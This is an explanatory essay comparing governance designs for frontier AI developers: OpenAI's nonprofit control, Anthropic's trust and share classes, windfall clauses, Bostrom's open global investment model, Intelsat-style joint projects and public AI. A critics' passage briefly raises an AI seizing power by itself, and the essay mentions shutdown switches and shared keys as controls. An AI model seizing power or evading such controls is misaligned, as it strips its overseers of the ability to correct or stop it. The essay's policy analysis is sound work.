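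Formally, the Foundation can replace the whole leadership, because directors can dismiss the chief executive. But when the new structure began, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

The best-known test of the nonprofit's power came in November 2023, when its board tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and most of the directors who had voted against Altman lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff.

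State attorneys general have had more success. They enforce charity law, since the people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. California's Rob Bonta, who accepted the restructuring, sued OpenAI a year later over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Attorneys general are better placed than the company's directors to challenge it because they don't depend on it for their jobs. But each answers to the voters of one state, and they usually act after something has gone wrong.

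### Who can remove Anthropic's directors

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the design, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts whose power to elect directors would grow over time. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Their appointees eventually became a majority of the board.

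The 2026 share sale added a second centre of power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out the five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
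| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders therefore control most shareholder votes, including the election of every director whom the Trust doesn't choose. If a majority of the founders can't agree, the votes attached to their share are cast in the same proportions as the public's. Other shareholders have almost no say until the founders' share disappears, which happens if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days.

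The trustees could appoint directors who would dismiss Dario Amodei, but their control is incomplete. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the share sale, the Trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive had the power to break a tie.

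The founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they act together, according to Mowshowitz. The Trust is therefore most useful when the staff are divided or agree with the trustees. It could lose a dispute like OpenAI's, in which employees united behind their chief executive. Outsiders can't check the exact rules because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. Under the original design, the company and large groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the agreement in court, but the public could not.

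Having no financial stake keeps the trustees independent, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice a danger or fight over it. The four trustees in office in October had worked in global health, security policy, central banking and physics. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The Trust has not had a public test comparable to OpenAI's in 2023.

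### Promises to share extreme profits

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. Cullen O'Keefe and other researchers proposed the idea in 2020. They tied the thresholds to the size of the world economy, so that only a company of unprecedented size would pay.

Suppose a company owes nothing on the part of its annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% on anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion and the company earns $2 trillion, it owes 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $800 billion. That comes to about $171 billion, or $21 for every person alive.

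A company gives up little by signing while such profits look unlikely, and it may win goodwill from staff and governments. But if the profits arrive, managers will have a strong incentive to avoid paying. They could shift income to a subsidiary that never signed, or spend it all on growth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a company that spends on that scale could dominate the market while reporting little profit. The clause would make winning a race slightly less valuable, but would otherwise do almost nothing for safety.

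OpenAI once had something similar. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit was to receive anything above the cap. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps. For a hypothetical $10 billion investment under such a cap, the table compares what the nonprofit would have received with what a 26% shareholding would bring.

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
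|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the second row. But it still gave up a large part of its claim in the extreme case the cap was meant for. A windfall clause would need an outside party, such as a government or an international fund, with the right to veto any change.

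According to Lichtenberg, each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and the company has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At $99 a share, the pledges would be worth about $133 billion and the fund about $84 billion. But donors usually decide who receives charitable money, and the people who need it can't vote them out.

### Opening the company to the world's investors

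In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a model in which companies build AGI under their host government's rules, people and governments everywhere can buy their shares, and the host commits not to seize them. He calls the current situation a rough version of this model and is undecided on whether there should be one company or several.

His example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. The host country would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. To make that promise more believable, the company could put data centres in several countries. Those countries could also hold digital keys, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of the countries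 kept sending a signed approval.

The design is meant to change the incentives of powerful people. Politicians, investors and pension funds that owned part of the company would lose money if the government seized it, so they would have a reason to defend the company. A rival country that owned shares would gain if the company succeeded, so it should be less desperate to win.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, shareholding would lower enmity. With a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.8 would reduce the risk of disaster from 80% to 75%. The benefit is modest, and Bostrom himself doesn't expect shareholding to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

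Owning shares also doesn't guarantee access to the technology. When the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a German investor in the company would have kept the investment but lost access to the models. Under this design, host governments could still ban unsafe products, but the owners who protect the company from seizure could also lobby against those bans. They might call a reasonable charge for dangerous models a punitive tax.

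### Would worldwide shareholding be more equal?

Bostrom argues that open investment would spread AGI's gains and influence more equally than an American national project would. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.

Suppose Americans, who are about 4.2% of humanity, share a project equally and everyone else gets nothing. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is then 1 minus the fraction of people who own a share, or 1 − 0.042 = 0.958. That is higher than Bostrom's estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership, which he inferred from figures on total wealth because nobody measures the coefficient for stocks directly.

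The same method gives results for other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US project, shared equally among Americans | 0.96 |
| The same project, with 5% of the gains shared equally among all people | 0.91 |
| Joint US–EU project, shared equally among their citizens | 0.90 |
| Company owned as widely as stocks in general | 0.90–0.92 |
| The same company, with 5% of the gains shared equally among all people | 0.86–0.87 |
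| Votes in that company if seven founders hold 50.1% | 0.95–0.96 |

Open investment has an advantage over a US national project, but the national project could match it by giving 5% of its gains to everyone. Founders' extra votes could also cancel open investment's advantage in influence. With a share structure like Anthropic's, voting power would be about as unequal as in a project that excluded everyone outside the United States.

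Even if founders had no extra votes, fund managers would cast many of the votes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares fund managers to elected representatives, but savers can't vote them out, although they can move their money.

The coefficient also doesn't show who gains. A poor American would do better under a national project that shared its profits equally, while a rich German would do better under open investment. A Kenyan without savings would get nothing from either unless someone chose to share the gains. Taxes could help, and Bostrom argues that they strengthen his case because governments would spend the revenue on people who own no stock. But much of that revenue would go to the host country, and a national project could pay for the same public services from its own profits.

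### What critics of the proposal said

In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic objected that the paper's model would reward founders and investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that society should hesitate to confiscate gains people made under the existing rules. He was open to higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but said a rate close to 100% would amount to seizure.

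Another reader thought that no foreign government could now believe an American promise. Bostrom called this an overstatement because foreigners still buy American assets in large amounts. He argued that if trust in other American commitments has fallen, property law may be the best basis left for a deal. That is plausible for ordinary assets, but nobody knows how well property law would hold up if officials thought one company's model could decide a war.

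Some critics said the model did nothing about an AI that seized power by itself. Bostrom answered that every way of building AGI has this problem, and that his model at least has two vetoes. One critic pointed out that an international agreement to halt development would address the danger directly. Bostrom thinks researchers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut it down. His paper compares ways to build AGI without asking whether anyone should, so the case for halting development falls outside its scope.

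In another exchange, a reader asked for bans on profitable but harmful products, and Bostrom said that his model allows such bans. The reader replied that strict bans would make the model less attractive to AI companies, whose support was supposed to be one of its advantages. This seems right. The model is easy to adopt partly because it requires little of the people who already have power, and stricter safety rules would make it harder to adopt.

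### Joint projects between governments

Governments could also own an AGI project together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, takes as its model Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969.

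MacAskill later drafted rules for an AGI version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a looser partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | MacAskill's AGI project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
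| **Members** | The US, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, with others joining later | The US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others can buy in | The US and democratic allies such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| **Ordinary decisions** | The US had 60.1% of votes at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5% | The US has 52% of votes | The US decides after informing or consulting allies |
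| **Major decisions** | The US needed members with another 12.5% of votes, or 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members | The US decides, but allies can withdraw |
| **Benefits for members** | Satellite service, investment returns and free access to inventions | Investment returns and a say in how the system is used | Access to the model online or through licensed organisations |
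| **Benefits for others** | They could join | Countries that stop training frontier models share 10% of the equity and get cheap, restricted access | Belfield leaves this open |

Intelsat's rules gave the United States' allies limited but real influence. European members could delay some decisions for 60 days, but after that the United States needed only the support of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The allies had also insisted on renegotiating the terms later, and from 1973 no country could hold more than 40% of the votes. Only the American share had been above that level.

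MacAskill's project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and its members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research elsewhere. That would leave fewer competitors and more time for safety work. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. The protection would fail if American staff obtained a complete copy, because they could run it in a data centre without a switch.

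His voting rule has a possible gap. The plan offers 23% of the equity to new members, including companies, but only countries can vote. If companies bought all of it and nobody else received those votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The only remaining check on major decisions would be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree, so that rule matters more than the size of the American stake.

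The benefits would also be very uneven. Half of the 10% reserved for other countries would be split equally among them, and the other half in proportion to population. If about 190 countries qualified, the American stake per person would be roughly 140 times Kenya's. The United States would pay for its stake, while Kenya would only have to refrain from frontier training, which it doesn't do now. Kenya would still be better off than under a national project that gave it nothing.

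Under Belfield's proposal, allied countries would have no votes, but they could refuse to supply money, researchers or equipment. The Netherlands makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips, so allies have real bargaining power while the United States needs their help. That power would shrink once the system was finished, especially if AGI could help the United States build its own chip industry. Allies would therefore do better to obtain votes and shared technical controls at the start than to rely on threatening to leave later.

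Belfield ranks such a partnership above private and national projects on legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility. He thinks a national project would be the most secure against theft. These rankings are his own judgement, and the closest precedent he cites, the F-35 fighter programme, is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Intelsat also shows how a joint project can end when its members' interests change. It had to charge all countries the same rates, so competition on busy routes lowered prices for poor countries too. But the end of the Cold War weakened America's reason to support those countries, and rich members lost interest. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

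### A public alternative

A government could build AI that competes with private models without replacing them. Schneier (2024), in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, compares this to the postal service. A transparent agency would offer everyone a decent model, and companies would have to match or beat its price, quality and ethical standards. The public could also influence choices that companies now make in private, such as how to use copyrighted works in training.

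The public model would limit what companies can charge only if its quality was close enough to that of private models. Suppose it costs users $8 a month and they value a private model at $6 a month more. The private company can't charge above $14 without losing them. If the private model improves until users value it at $30 more, the limit rises to $38, and the public model no longer prevents the company from charging $20.

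Keeping up would be difficult. Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and commercial AI infrastructure, criticises a similar proposal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. That proposal, in a 2024 Vanderbilt University report, was for the government to build its own chips, data centres and models. Lockwood calls the hope of hiring leading AI experts cheaply because they believe in the mission "patently absurd". He argues that money alone wouldn't keep them either, because they also want a clear purpose and a workplace that supports high performers. He adds that public laboratories already achieve a lot by working with private suppliers, and that anyone, including the government, can contribute to the open software behind much of today's AI.

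His criticism applies most strongly to an attempt to copy the whole industry. Switzerland has shown that a smaller version can work. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a publicly funded computer. Anyone can download and adapt it, and inspect how it was trained. It covers more than a thousand languages, including many that companies have little commercial reason to serve. But it was never among the most capable models, so although it gives people an alternative for ordinary tasks, it puts little pressure on the companies closest to AGI.

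A public model could also come under political control. The US administration that restricted "woke AI" in federal purchases could impose the same restrictions on a model it owned. An independent agency and published training methods would make such interference easier to detect. Neither would stop private companies from racing, and a public laboratory that tried to match them could end up racing too.

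### Scoring the designs

The table rates each arrangement as good, fair or poor on the three tests of the public interest. It assumes a democratic state with working courts. The ratings for open global investment and the joint projects are less certain because nobody has built AGI under those rules, and no company has ever had to pay out under a windfall clause.

| Arrangement | How widely benefits spread | Protection from harm | How much say people have |
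|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary company** | Fair: it sells cheaply to many people, but owners keep the profits | Poor: it pays for little of the harm to outsiders | Poor: customers can leave, but only shareholders vote |
| **State laboratory** | Fair: it can share income at home, but secrecy limits access and foreigners may get nothing | Fair: it can wait without losing sales, but may race rivals and is hard to regulate | Fair: citizens can vote leaders out, but may not know what they are doing |
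| **Company with a benefit charter or trust** | Fair: it sells like any company, and large gifts depend on its owners | Fair: directors can put safety first, but the public can't make them | Poor: founders, trustees or a foundation choose the directors |
| **Windfall clause** | Fair: it could pay people everywhere, but only after extreme profits | Poor: it hardly changes decisions about testing or release | Poor: the public can't stop the company from weakening it |
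| **Open global investment** | Fair: anyone with savings can invest, but most people have few | Fair: the company and the host state can each stop a release, but investors may resist safety rules | Poor: votes follow wealth, and founders may hold extra ones |
| **MacAskill's joint project** | Fair: other countries get a share, but the US gets about half | Fair: less competition leaves time for safety, but one failure could affect everyone | Fair: allies can block major decisions, but most countries can't |
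| **Belfield's allied partnership** | Fair: members get access, but outsiders have no guarantee | Fair: allies share security and evidence, but the US can overrule them | Poor: allies can object or leave, but have no vote |
| **Public AI beside private companies** | Good: everyone can use a basic model cheaply or free | Poor: private developers can go on racing | Fair: voters can influence the public model, but not its rivals |
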